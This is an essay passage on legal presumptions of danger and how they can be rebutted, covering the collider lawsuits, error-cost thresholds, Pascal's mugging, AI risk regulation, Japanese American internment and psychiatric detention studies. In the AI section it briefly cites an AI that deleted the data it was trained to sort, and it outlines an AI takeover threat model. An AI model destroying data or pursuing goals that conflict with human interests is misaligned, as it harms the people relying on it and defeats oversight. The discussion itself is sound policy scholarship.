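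This resembles nuclear licensing in the United States, where Utah had to support its accident scenario before the applicant had to answer it. Once the objector has met that initial duty, the German standard is very strict. If experts discuss a catastrophic possibility, or at least cannot fully exclude it, the state must take precautions, and it must hold back if it is involved in creating the risk. A literal reading of that standard could have covered the collider, since physicists had published papers about black holes that might not evaporate. Much therefore depends on distinguishing possibilities that experts take seriously from those they merely have not disproved.

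In both countries the people who feared the harm carried the burden of proof, the reverse of what happens under a presumption of danger. If a statute had presumed that colliders were dangerous, CERN would have had to present the cosmic-ray argument and its extensions, and a judge would have had to decide whether to believe them. The German court avoided that task by leaving scientific disputes to the government, which could rely on established knowledge. The court did not consider how likely the established view was to be wrong.

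### Judging how scientists reached their conclusion

Johnson thought courts could do better. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he argues that the usual analysis for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to stop someone from acting, begins to fail when the alleged harm is the end of the planet. A judge normally weighs the harm to each side and the likelihood that the plaintiff is right. When one possible harm is the death of everyone, even a tiny likelihood of it can outweigh anything on the other side, but a judge can't estimate that likelihood without understanding the physics.

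Johnson proposed that judges examine the reliability of the process that produced the safety argument instead of checking the argument itself. A judge who can't follow a calculation about neutron stars can still find out who paid for it, whether outsiders checked it, and whether the people who did it stood to lose from a different answer. American judges already do something similar with expert witnesses when they ask whether a method has a known error rate or has been peer reviewed.

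A judge would have had plenty to ask about the collider. The Department of Energy supported its claim of safety with a report by CERN's own safety assessment group, and Mangano worked at CERN. But his paper with Giddings was public, so critics could challenge it in detail. In the Brookhaven case, the physicist Adrian Kent found mistakes in how different versions of the safety analysis stated the probabilities. They may have been only typing errors, but a careful clerk could have spotted them and asked what else had not been checked.

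One objection is that anyone can allege a chance of error in any safety argument. If that were enough, no evidence from the affected party could rebut a presumption of danger. The World Trade Organization's judges refused to let "theoretical uncertainty" justify a ban for much the same reason. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a related worry that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count, someone could block almost anything by describing a large enough disaster.

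Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. But no plausible mechanism connects the two events, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, and the two risks cancel out. An argument that pencils are safe might be flawed, but the flaw would give no particular reason to expect a disaster. An objector must therefore give some reason to doubt the safety argument and some reason to fear P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if that argument is flawed, and objectors could do both for few activities.

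They also apply the objection to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are mistaken and people should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10 percent chance raises a stated risk of one in a billion to about one in 10 million in their example. But this reply still relies on their assumed error rates. Someone who thinks the risk after a flaw is one in a million, as in the first row of the table, has much less reason to worry.

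Johnson's proposal has a different weakness, which Littlewood and Strigini's work on software exposes. They asked how far a good track record supports trust in a development method. Starting from ignorance, if a method has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it will succeed next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

A group that had produced 98 sound safety arguments in a row would still have a 1-in-100 chance of producing a flawed one next. It would need 998 to bring that chance down to 1 in 1,000, and no group has written nearly that many reports on the end of the world. A judge who looks only at the process can find good reasons to distrust an argument, but not enough evidence to certify that it is almost certainly right. If the law presumes danger and requires a very small probability of harm to rebut that presumption, this kind of inquiry will usually favor the presumption.

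The proposal works better if the judge requires the objector to identify a specific weakness in the argument, or in how it was produced, and explain how the catastrophe could follow if the argument failed at that point. The other side could then repair the argument or offer one that avoids the disputed step. Critics of the collider had one objection that meets this test. The first reassurances assumed that black holes would evaporate, which nobody had observed, and a black hole that didn't evaporate might grow. Giddings and Mangano answered with an argument from the survival of old stars, which doesn't assume evaporation. But this procedure can deal only with flaws that someone has noticed, and for five years nobody noticed the one in the Brookhaven argument.

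## How strict the standard of rebuttal should be

Nobody can prove that a harm is impossible, so a legal presumption of danger can be rebutted only if the law allows some remaining doubt. How much doubt it should allow depends on how bad it would be to accept a rebuttal wrongly and how bad it would be to reject one wrongly. Decision theory has a simple formula for this that works well for ordinary harms, but when the possible loss is unlimited, it sets a standard that no evidence could meet.

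### The error-cost threshold

Suppose that a product is either safe or dangerous, and that a regulator must decide whether to keep a restriction on it. Let p be the probability that the product is dangerous, C₁ the loss from restricting a product that is safe, and C₂ the loss from releasing one that is dangerous. Keeping the restriction has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C₁, and lifting it has an expected loss of p × C₂. The regulator should keep the restriction when the second figure is larger than the first, which is the same as

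p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

The ordinary standards of proof fit this formula. In a lawsuit over money, mistakes in either direction are about equally bad, so the threshold is one-half, which is the preponderance standard. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

Suppose that restricting a technology would cost $10 billion if it is safe, and releasing it would cost $10 trillion if it is dangerous. Restriction then has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of danger exceeds 10 / 10,010, or about 1 in 1,000. To rebut a presumption of danger, the developer would have to make the regulator about 99.9 percent sure that the technology is safe. This standard is stricter than the one a prosecutor faces because the disaster would cost a thousand times as much as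 the mistaken restriction.

In the table, C₁ stays at $10 billion and C₂ varies. The last column shows, by the rule of three, how many independent trials without a failure the developer would need if it had no other evidence.

| Loss from releasing something dangerous (C₂) | Threshold | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1 in 101 | About 300 |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 1,001 | About 3,000 |
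| $600 trillion | 1 in 60,001 | About 180,000 |
| $10 quadrillion | 1 in 1,000,001 | About 3 million |
| Unlimited | 0 | No number is enough |

The $600 trillion figure is the legal scholar Richard Posner's minimum estimate of the cost of human extinction. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022), a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, cites it and adds that many other estimates are far higher.

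An affected party can also rebut the presumption by challenging the two losses. If the restriction would cost $100 billion, the threshold in the main example rises to about 1 in 100. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that early laws on new technologies have hidden costs because they protect established companies and suppress experiments. Such costs belong in C₁, but a developer who relies on them has to show how much this restriction would cost, not just cite a general warning.

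### When the possible loss has no limit

As the loss C₂ grows, the probability of harm needed to justify the restriction falls toward zero. If the loss is unlimited, any probability above zero justifies the restriction, and no evidence can reduce a probability to zero.

The problem arises well before C₂ is infinite. In one of Ord and colleagues' examples, the chance of a flaw in the safety argument left a risk of about one in 10 million, however low the argument's own figure was. With C₁ at $10 billion, the threshold drops below that level once C₂ passes about $100 quadrillion, roughly 165 times Posner's estimate. Beyond that point, a developer with the same chance of error could not rebut the presumption.

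Economists faced a similar problem in climate policy. Phillips-Robins describes an estimate that gives a 5 percent chance of more than five degrees of warming if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, warming above about six degrees is very unlikely. If extreme outcomes are more likely than that curve implies, the chance of more than ten degrees could exceed 1 percent. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that with enough weight on such extremes, and standard assumptions about how people value consumption, the expected loss becomes infinite, in which case society should spend almost everything it has on prevention.

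Phillips-Robins rejects treating extinction as an infinite loss, since extinction is the worst that can happen and people accept some risk of death for other things they value. But once an analyst treats the loss as finite, the answer depends heavily on the size assigned to it, and that choice is somewhat arbitrary.

This is Pascal's mugging again. In the story Nick Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger keeps raising the promised reward until it outweighs the doubt.

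### Sliding scales and worst cases

Courts already use a sliding scale, requiring less proof when the potential harm is graver. The majority in *Ethyl* traded probability against severity in this way, and the German constitutional court stated a similar rule in the collider case. This approach has the same flaw as the error-cost formula because it applies the same reasoning in words.

The scale works better if the severity of the restriction varies too, as it did in *Reserve Mining*, where weak evidence of danger justified a gradual remedy but not immediate closure. Suppose that a safety test costs $10 million and a ban costs $10 billion, that either would prevent a $10 trillion disaster, and that the probability of disaster is 1 in 100,000. The test is worth its cost if the probability is above about 1 in a million, and the ban if it is above about 1 in 1,000, so the regulator should require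 only the test. A presumption can reasonably rest on weak evidence if it imposes only cheap duties. Varying the restriction doesn't help if the loss is unlimited, because the ban would then be justified as well.

All of this assumes some value for p. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Harvard law professor Sunstein considers what regulators should do without one. He starts from the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, and uncertainty, where they know what might happen but not how likely it is.

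One possible rule for decisions under uncertainty is maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two gambles. In the first you receive either $100 or a bullet, and in the second either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds should probably take the second. The same reasoning can support what Sunstein calls a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators take elaborate steps against potentially horrific risks even if nobody can say how likely they are.

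Sunstein accepts the maximin rule only within limits, and thinks it makes most sense when one option's worst outcome is much worse than the other's and avoiding it doesn't sacrifice a great deal. A society that followed maximin everywhere could spend all its money on hazards of unknown probability and have nothing left for an extremely bad one with a 90 percent chance of happening. He writes that eliminating the worst outcomes of AI would also forfeit extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He thinks no simple rule settles the hardest cases, though strong protective measures are reasonable if the regulator can't prudently wait to learn more. He adds that two favorite examples of earlier writers on maximin, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date.

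Phillips-Robins denies that policymakers ever face this kind of uncertainty. On this view, a regulator who permits a technology is betting that its benefits exceed its harms, whether or not she states the odds. Sunstein answers an older version of this argument, from Milton Friedman, by noting that his own two Labrador retrievers also make choices that imply probabilities about strangers and mysterious noises. Likewise, a regulator's choice doesn't show that she had any basis for the odds it implies.

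Sunstein seems right on this point, but Phillips-Robins has a more practical objection. No available policy rules out the worst possible pandemic, so a regulator can't use maximin to decide which policy to choose or how much to spend on it.

Under Sunstein's conditions, an affected party can still show, when p is unknown, that the restriction would sacrifice large benefits or that the worst outcome is less bad than people fear. It can also show that p lies within some range, which may be enough. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000, a range from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,000 supports release because every value in it is below the threshold.

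### Cut-offs and credible mechanisms

A regulator could instead ignore every probability below a fixed cut-off, as nuclear regulators did in Skull Valley. A cut-off defeats Pascal's mugger, because a larger promise no longer makes up for a tiny probability. The usual objection is that any cut-off is arbitrary, and Phillips-Robins supports this objection with an argument by small steps. A 99.999 percent chance of saving a million lives is better than the certainty of saving one. A slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more lives seems better still, and so on. Someone who accepts every step will eventually prefer a minute chance of an astronomical benefit. If each step reduces the probability by a thousandth of 1 percent, it falls below one in a million after about 1.4 million steps. To avoid this conclusion, she has to refuse a step that looks just like the one before.

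Arbitrariness alone isn't a decisive objection in law. Speed limits are arbitrary too, and with a known cut-off the affected party at least knows what to prove. A more serious problem is that the result can depend on how someone divides up the risk. Suppose a disaster could happen in 20 separate ways, each with a probability of 1 in 2 million. Each falls below a one-in-a-million cut-off, but together they add up to about 1 in 100,000, so the law would have to apply the cut-off to the total.

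Phillips-Robins adds that different harms need different cut-offs. A 1-in-10,000 risk of an accident at a nuclear plant might be acceptable while a 1-in-100,000 risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not. To set those cut-offs, a regulator needs estimates of both probability and loss, and once she has them, she might as well weigh costs and benefits directly.

Requiring a credible mechanism works better than a cut-off for hypothetical harms, because there is no estimate to compare with the cut-off. Gardiner would apply maximin only to "credible threats", which is close to the test in *Pfizer*. Pascal's mugger fails this test because he can name any reward but can't explain how he would deliver it. The requirement also gives the affected party something to disprove. If a drug for farm animals can hurt people only by spreading resistant bacteria, its maker can test whether the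 bacteria spread.

Requiring a "credible" mechanism is to some extent another cut-off, since "credible" partly means probable enough. But judges can often tell whether a step has evidence behind it without agreeing on a number, as they did in *Pfizer*. The requirement decides only whether a harm counts, and doesn't distinguish a mechanism that leads to disaster once in a hundred cases from one that does so once in a billion. Choosing between a test and a ban therefore still requires at least a rough probability. The requirement also misses dangers nobody has thought of, like the reaction the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb overlooked.

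Phillips-Robins similarly recommends that when a federal agency's analysis depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, the agency should also make a plausible case in words. A claim that a policy will save billions of lives suggests a mistake, even though a claim that it will save ten may be believable. In some statistical models, the expected value of an action falls as the claimed benefit rises, because the claim loses credibility faster than the benefit grows.

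### Tokson and Broughel on advanced AI

Tokson (2024), a law professor, argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that governments should regulate AI even though nobody can calculate the risk precisely. He imagines that government scientists report that a new technology could cause enormous harm but that they can't quantify the risk, and that most researchers in the field believe the technology is likely to be remarkably dangerous. He thinks few people would want the government to do nothing, and he recommends a maximin approach when a technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. As evidence that AI creates such a risk, he cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or something equivalent.

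The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are guesses. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, and astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones, but nobody has comparable data or an established theory for extinction caused by AI. They point to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record on other questions, put it at 0.38 percent. The middle half of the experts' estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 percent.

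A forecaster's good record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stated probabilities hold forecasters accountable. That is true for ordinary events, but Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation suggests that stated probabilities provide hardly any accountability for very rare ones.

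Tokson responds that people can estimate three probabilities separately and multiply them: that someone builds an AI more capable than humans, that its goals conflict with human interests, and that it then causes extinction. He finds precedents for each. Programs already beat people at chess and Go, an AI trained to sort data deleted it instead, and humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level.

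The precedents are better evidence for the steps in Tokson's argument than for any particular probability. If the three chances were, for illustration, 30, 10 and 10 percent, their product would be 0.3 percent. But if each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the product could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 8 percent, which could put it above or below a threshold of 0.1 percent. Tokson's argument is therefore more persuasive as a description of a mechanism than as a calculation of its probability.

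James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes much regulation, had raised the opposite worry about a year earlier in *Rules for Robots*. He objects that advocates of AI regulation sometimes use the possible end of humanity to shut down debate, since almost any cost looks worth bearing to prevent it. He calls this Pascal's mugging. He would require "demonstrating the existence of the problem empirically" and proving that the proposed solution will work.

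Broughel is right that an enormous claimed loss can't replace evidence, and Tokson's maximin rule is open to this objection unless "nontrivial" excludes risks that someone has merely described. But if Broughel's first demand means that the catastrophe must already have happened, no evidence could satisfy it in time, and it would create a presumption of safety as hard to rebut as OSHA's presumption about carcinogens. He expects early signs of trouble before an AI catastrophe, and he accepts strict controls in some cases, such as software that would probably make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. He can't have seen a disaster caused by such software, so his case for controlling it also relies on a mechanism by which it could cause harm.

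His argument for relying on markets by default is weaker. He lists eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. They differ in whether anyone can build it, how dangerous it would be and whether prevention is feasible. Market-led adaptation is the better choice in four of them, and prevention is never clearly better. But counting scenarios doesn't measure how likely each one is or how bad a mistake would be, and the error-cost threshold depends on both.

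Demands for more proof can also be a tactic. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, describes a December 1953 meeting at which American cigarette executives decided to ask for more research rather than attack the findings about smoking directly. He accuses today's AI companies of a different tactic, flooding public debate with possible future risks. Neither motive shows whether a claim is true, but a law that states in advance what evidence would be enough leaves less room for both tactics.

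### Hypothetical harms on both sides

An affected party may answer one hypothetical harm with another, arguing that delay may lead to deaths that the technology would have prevented, or that a less careful competitor may release it first. Broughel makes both arguments. He cites golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, which some estimates say regulation delayed by as much as ten years. He also warns that a pause in AI development could help rogue states and terrorists by holding back well-intentioned companies.

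Pascal's original wager has the same difficulty. He argued that even a small chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. The blog post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* repeats the classic objection that many religions promise eternal bliss, so the wager gives no reason to join one over another. Similarly, Phillips-Robins observes that research on new pathogens might help stop the next pandemic or might cause it. If a regulator may count an unlimited loss from release and a developer may count an unlimited loss from delay, the formula compares two infinite losses and gives no answer.

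One hypothetical harm can offset another, but only if both meet the same evidential standard. Suppose a regulator claims, without evidence, a 1-in-1,000 chance that releasing a technology will cause a $10 trillion loss. The developer claims, also without evidence, the same chance that delaying it will cause an equal loss. Each claim represents an expected loss of $10 billion, so they cancel out. If the law required evidence of a mechanism from only one side, only the other side's claim would count, and the result would depend on who had to provide evidence rather than on the technology.

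Narayanan and Kapoor reject this symmetry. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which amounts to a presumption of safety. That is a defensible way to decide cases where the evidence is even. But they also claim that restrictions on AI development are likely to *increase* the risk of extinction, and putting the burden of proof on the other side doesn't make that prediction more reliable. A reader commenting on the essay asked how they could be confident of it if forecasts are so unreliable.

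Under a common standard, some harms of delay are easy to include. If a clinical trial indicates that a drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, a two-year delay would lead to about 2,000 deaths, and this belongs in C₁ as an ordinary estimate. The claims that some future AI system will cure cancer or that it will kill everyone both need evidence for the steps in between.

A developer who warns of a less careful competitor should likewise have to show that the competitor exists, could soon catch up and is beyond the reach of the law. If it can, the effect is large. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, points out that a high probability of disaster doesn't by itself justify an action. What matters is the chance that the action will prevent the disaster. If r is the chance that a restriction prevents a disaster that would otherwise occur, the threshold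 becomes

C₁ / (C₁ + r × C₂)

In the main example, r was 1 and the threshold was about 0.1 percent. If a competitor would cause the same disaster anyway in 99 cases out of 100, r is 0.01 and the threshold rises to about 9 percent. Both medians from the forecasting tournament fall between these thresholds. The comparison is only illustrative, since extinction would cost far more than $10 trillion, but it shows that evidence about competitors can matter as much as a better forecast.

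If neither side can support its predicted disaster, only the known harm of the restriction remains, and the regulator should lift it. Supporters of precaution can reply that a regulator can later lift a mistaken restriction but cannot reverse a catastrophe. This is a good argument for a temporary restriction while people gather evidence, though deaths caused by delay are irreversible too. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose such a policy. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a trial in a controlled "sandbox", then uses the trial results to decide whether to release the algorithm or withdraw it. In their economic model, this produces the best outcome for society even when developers and regulators disagree about the risk, but in practice its value depends on what the trial can detect.

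## Presumptions that no evidence can defeat

The value of a trial also depends on whether the regulator would accept a good result. Some presumptions of danger, called *unfalsifiable presumptions*, are legally rebuttable, but the officials who apply them would not accept any obtainable evidence as sufficient. OSHA's policy on carcinogens came close to being one, because the agency demanded proof of a safe dose while believing that nobody could provide it.

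A presumption of dangerousness can deny an affected party a real chance of rebuttal in three ways. The legislature can make the presumption conclusive, which openly rules out rebuttal. Officials can use a weak test, which relies on evidence about the individual case that can't separate the safe from the dangerous. Or officials can treat an event as proof of danger when they would have treated its absence as proof of danger too. A legislature may have good reasons for a conclusive presumption, and researchers may be able to improve a weak test, but counting both an event and its absence as proof is a logical error that more evidence can't correct.

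### A check from probability theory

Let H be the claim that someone is dangerous, and let E be some piece of evidence, such as nervousness in an interview. The rules of probability require that

P(H) = P(H|E) P(E) + P(H|not E) P(not E)

The left side is the probability of danger before the interview. The right side is the average of the two probabilities the official might hold afterward, weighted by how likely each result is. An average can't be lower than both of the numbers being averaged, so if nervousness would raise the probability of danger, calm must lower it.

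Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a man is dangerous and a 40 percent chance that he will seem nervous in an interview. If nervousness would raise her estimate to 45 percent, calm has to reduce it to 20 percent, because 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.30. If she says nervousness would raise it to 50 percent and calm would raise it to 40 percent, the weighted average is 44 percent. She should then have said 44 percent before the interview, which is only an excuse for a belief she already held.

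Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates the error with witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women, complained in 1631 that a wicked life and a virtuous life were both taken as proof of a woman's guilt, because witches were said to pretend to be good. Fear and courage in prison were both taken as proof too. Spee could see the pattern because he knew many cases. Anyone who followed a single trial would have heard only half of the argument, which might have sounded reasonable.

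The formula still holds when the test is weak. *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior*, by the sociologist Henry Steadman, describes a study of men whom New York courts had found unfit to stand trial for felonies. Two psychiatrists had rated each defendant as dangerous or not, and the researchers followed both groups for three years. The table shows the percentage of each group with each outcome.

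| Outcome | Rated dangerous | Rated not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Assault during first hospital stay | 42 | 36 |
| Assault in a civil hospital after transfer | 8 | 0 |
| Return to hospital for a violent act | 3 | 2 |
| Assault after readmission | 29 | 19 |
| Arrest after release | 49 | 54 |
| Arrest for a violent crime after release | 14 | 16 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Of the 166 people released into the community, 24 (14.5 percent) were later arrested for violent crimes. Knowing the psychiatrists' rating would have changed that estimate by less than two percentage points for either group, and in the wrong direction. A judge who knew these results could ignore the rating without being inconsistent, but would be wrong to detain someone because of it.

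The groups, 96 people rated dangerous and 70 rated not dangerous, were too small to prove that the ratings were worthless. The data are also consistent with a true rate of violent arrest up to about nine percentage points higher among those rated dangerous. A team at Bridgewater, Massachusetts, reported much better results, mostly with sex offenders. Violent offenses followed 8 percent of the 386 releases it had recommended and 34.7 percent of the 49 that courts ordered against its advice. Steadman objects that some patients in the second group had been free for much longer. Even if the figures are taken at face value, the team was wrong about nearly two patients in that group for every one it was right about.

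### The sabotage that had not happened

In February 1942, about ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Lieutenant General John DeWitt, the army commander on the West Coast, recommended that the government remove people of Japanese ancestry, including American citizens, from the region. He wrote that more than 112,000 potential enemies were at large and seemed to be organized. None of them had committed sabotage, and he called this "a disturbing and confirming indication that such action will be taken". Digital History's *Personal Justice Denied*, an online excerpt from a later federal inquiry, includes the passage.

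Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, made the same argument at a congressional hearing that month. According to *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007), he called the lack of subversive activity "the most ominous sign in our whole situation".

The best defense of this reasoning is that trained saboteurs might wait for an invasion. Suppose an official started with a 70 percent probability that there were no saboteurs, 20 percent that there were saboteurs who would strike early, and 10 percent that there were saboteurs who would wait. Suppose also that early strikers had an 80 percent chance of acting by February. After a quiet winter, the three probabilities become about 83, 5 and 12 percent. Saboteurs who would wait are now slightly more likely, but the total probability of saboteurs has fallen from 30 to 17 percent. DeWitt could have argued that the quiet winter did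 not rule out an attack, but he could not coherently treat it as evidence of saboteurs unless he also treated sabotage as evidence against them.

On February 3, DeWitt told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that Japanese spies on shore were regularly communicating with submarines, and he took this as a reason for alarm. The inquiry's full report, *Personal Justice Denied*, finds that he ignored contrary evidence from the Federal Communications Commission, which monitored radio traffic. Within weeks, he treated the absence of sabotage as evidence of danger too. Spying and sabotage are different acts, so this doesn't strictly prove a contradiction, but he saw danger in both supposed hostile activity and inactivity.

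Japanese Americans could do little to answer DeWitt, who thought that ancestry determined loyalty whatever a person's citizenship or upbringing. Congressman Leland Ford of Los Angeles suggested that patriotic Japanese Americans could prove their patriotism by agreeing to enter a camp, so both loyal and disloyal people would have ended up in camps.

On February 19, President Roosevelt signed the order authorizing the removals. More than 110,000 people spent time in the camps, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Overturns Japanese-American's 1942 Curfew Conviction*. DeWitt's recommendation made the military case, but the argument about sabotage probably wasn't decisive by itself. The inquiry describes intense pressure from politicians, newspapers and farmers who competed with Japanese Americans. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, told the attorney general that the demand for mass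 removal rested mainly on "public and political pressure rather than on factual data".

At first, the courts accepted the military's judgment. Gordon Hirabayashi, a citizen born in Seattle whose loyalty nobody questioned, refused to obey the curfew or report for removal. In 1943 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld his conviction. The government had argued that some Japanese Americans were probably disloyal and that there was no time to find out which. Justice Douglas wrote that treating people as a group might be the only practical option when "the peril is great and the time is short".

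DeWitt had given a different reason in a report he sent to Washington two months before the decision. He wrote that nobody could reliably separate the loyal from the disloyal, so time had not been the problem. War Department officials proposed about 55 changes. They had him remove that passage, add that "time was of the essence" and delete a statement that the exclusion would last for the rest of the war. They then tried to destroy every copy of the original.

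A researcher found the only surviving copy of the original report in 1982. Judge Schroeder (1987), in *Hirabayashi v. US*, upheld a trial court's findings that the report rested on racial stereotypes and that the government had suppressed it. Her court vacated both of Hirabayashi's convictions, and another court had vacated Fred Korematsu's in 1984. Edward Ennis, in *Office Memorandum*, told a fellow Justice Department lawyer that even the revised report contained "numerous false statements", including the claim about radio contact with submarines, and advised the government not to cite it.

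When time is short, officials can act on a presumption of danger for a few weeks and then hold hearings. But hearings are pointless if nobody can ever tell who is dangerous, so the restriction has no natural end. The government won its case by arguing that time was short, although its general believed that the dangerous people could never be identified.

### Why mistaken restrictions stay hidden

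After the army moved people inland, nobody could observe how they would have behaved on the coast. Supporters of the policy could credit the camps with every month that passed without sabotage.

In any system of preventive detention, detained people also cannot show that they would have done no harm. Suppose that a hospital holds 100 people as dangerous. They commit no attacks outside, whether 90 of them or only 5 would have attacked someone if released. The comparisons of defendants under the federal bail presumption also lack evidence of what detained defendants would have done if released. Steadman argues that this lack of evidence is why the public trusted psychiatrists' predictions despite their poor record. Few psychiatric patients are violent, and those whom doctors wrongly call dangerous rarely get the chance to show that they are not.

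Mistaken releases, by contrast, make the news. In 1973 and 1974, Albany County, New York, had four troubling cases involving defendants who had been in psychiatric hospitals. Two of the men allegedly killed someone, one killed himself during his trial, and one ranted in court for 20 minutes. A local newspaper wrote that state officials who could not recognize dangerous patients should not be in their jobs, a criticism newspapers do not make when officials hold a patient who would have lived quietly at home.

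Officials know they are more likely to lose their jobs for missing a threat than for restricting someone harmless. DeWitt said he was "not going to be a second General Short", referring to the army commander who lost his post after Pearl Harbor. Officials therefore have little reason to look for false positives, and the restriction itself prevents anyone else from finding them. Researchers usually learn how many there were only when someone outside the system forces officials to release people.

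### The Baxstrom and Dixon patients

In 1966 the Supreme Court unintentionally forced such a release. Johnnie Baxstrom had been sentenced to two and a half to three years for assault in New York. Officials moved him to a prison hospital for the mentally ill and kept him there after his sentence ended in 1961 because psychiatrists considered him too dangerous for an ordinary psychiatric hospital. In *Baxstrom v. Herold*, the Court held that New York had denied him equal protection, since other people facing commitment could have a jury decide whether they were mentally ill and a court decide whether they were dangerous. Chief Justice Earl Warren, who had considered the absence of sabotage ominous 24 years earlier, wrote the opinion.

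New York then transferred 967 patients from its two hospitals for the "criminally insane" to 18 civil hospitals, whose staff were afraid of them. Steadman's *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* reports what happened over the next four and a half years. He and his colleagues, including Joseph Cocozza, collected the records of all 967 patients and coded those of all 47 women and a sample of 199 men in detail.

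About 20 percent of the patients assaulted someone in a hospital or in the community. Only 26 of the 967 went back to a hospital for the criminally insane, though Steadman's later chapter puts the number at 24. Roughly half left the civil hospitals at some point. The 121 released patients in the sample spent an average of more than two years in the community. Police arrested 21 of them, and courts convicted nine. Only three of the convictions were for felonies. A jury freed Baxstrom himself in May 1966, and he died of epileptic seizures about two weeks later.

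If the psychiatrists meant that each patient would probably attack someone, they were wrong about four out of five. But the study has several limits, some of which favor the psychiatrists.

*The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972) found that after four years about half of the 967 patients were still in civil hospitals and 27 percent were in the community. Nobody knows how those who stayed in hospital would have behaved outside. Arrest records also miss unreported and unsolved crimes. The patients were middle-aged and had spent an average of 14 years in secure hospitals, and Steadman warned that younger people newly entering these hospitals might be more dangerous. He also denied that his results meant the hospitals should close.

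He also compared the Baxstrom patients, who were moved by court order, with 359 patients whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer during the previous two years. Six percent of the approved patients had a record of assault, against 20 percent of the Baxstrom patients. Among those later released, the arrest rates were 12 percent for the approved patients and 17 percent for the Baxstrom patients. The psychiatrists had selected a safer group, but its men were also about ten years older, which may explain much of the difference. Under the presumption, nearly all the Baxstrom patients were treated as a threat because they belonged to a group with a somewhat higher risk.

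The researchers had little success finding a better rule. Patients who returned to the secure hospitals were younger and had more serious criminal histories, yet more than 90 percent of those with the most serious histories did not return. When few people in a group will cause harm, even a useful warning sign produces many false positives.

A second natural experiment followed *Dixon v. Attorney General* (1971), in which a federal court held that Pennsylvania had unconstitutionally committed patients to its maximum-security hospital. In *The criminally insane*, Thornberry and Jacoby studied 586 patients who left as a result, none of whom the hospital had officially declared cured. About 14 percent were known to have hurt someone over four years, according to the psychologist John Monahan's 1981 review of research on predicting violence. The similarity to the New York result makes it less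 likely that Steadman had studied an unusually harmless group. But both studies are limited to patients who had already spent years in a secure hospital.

### What the Constitution allows

The Supreme Court has nevertheless allowed states to presume danger from a single past act. Michael Jones had tried to steal a jacket from a department store in Washington, D.C., an offense with a maximum sentence of one year. A court acquitted him by reason of insanity and committed him to a hospital. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the justices held by five votes to four that the acquittal was enough to justify holding him, even for longer than the maximum sentence. The acquittal established that he had committed a crime and that he had been mentally ill. The justices accepted the crime as evidence of danger and presumed that the illness had continued. He could win release only by proving that he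 was no longer ill or no longer dangerous.

Jones's lawyers cited research showing that psychiatrists predict violence poorly. The majority replied that Congress's power to legislate did not depend on that research, and that uncertainty was a reason for courts to defer to legislatures. This answer is weak when the patient bears the burden of proof, because experts who cannot reliably predict violence cannot reliably predict its absence either.

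In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the Court ruled by another five-to-four vote that a state cannot keep holding an insanity acquittee who is no longer mentally ill just because he might be dangerous. Terry Foucha had been acquitted by reason of insanity of burglary and a firearms offense, and his doctors later found no mental illness. Louisiana kept him anyway because he had not proved that he was safe. One doctor had said he would not feel comfortable certifying that Foucha posed no danger. Foucha could not have disproved the doctor's discomfort, but under the ruling it was enough to show that he had recovered.

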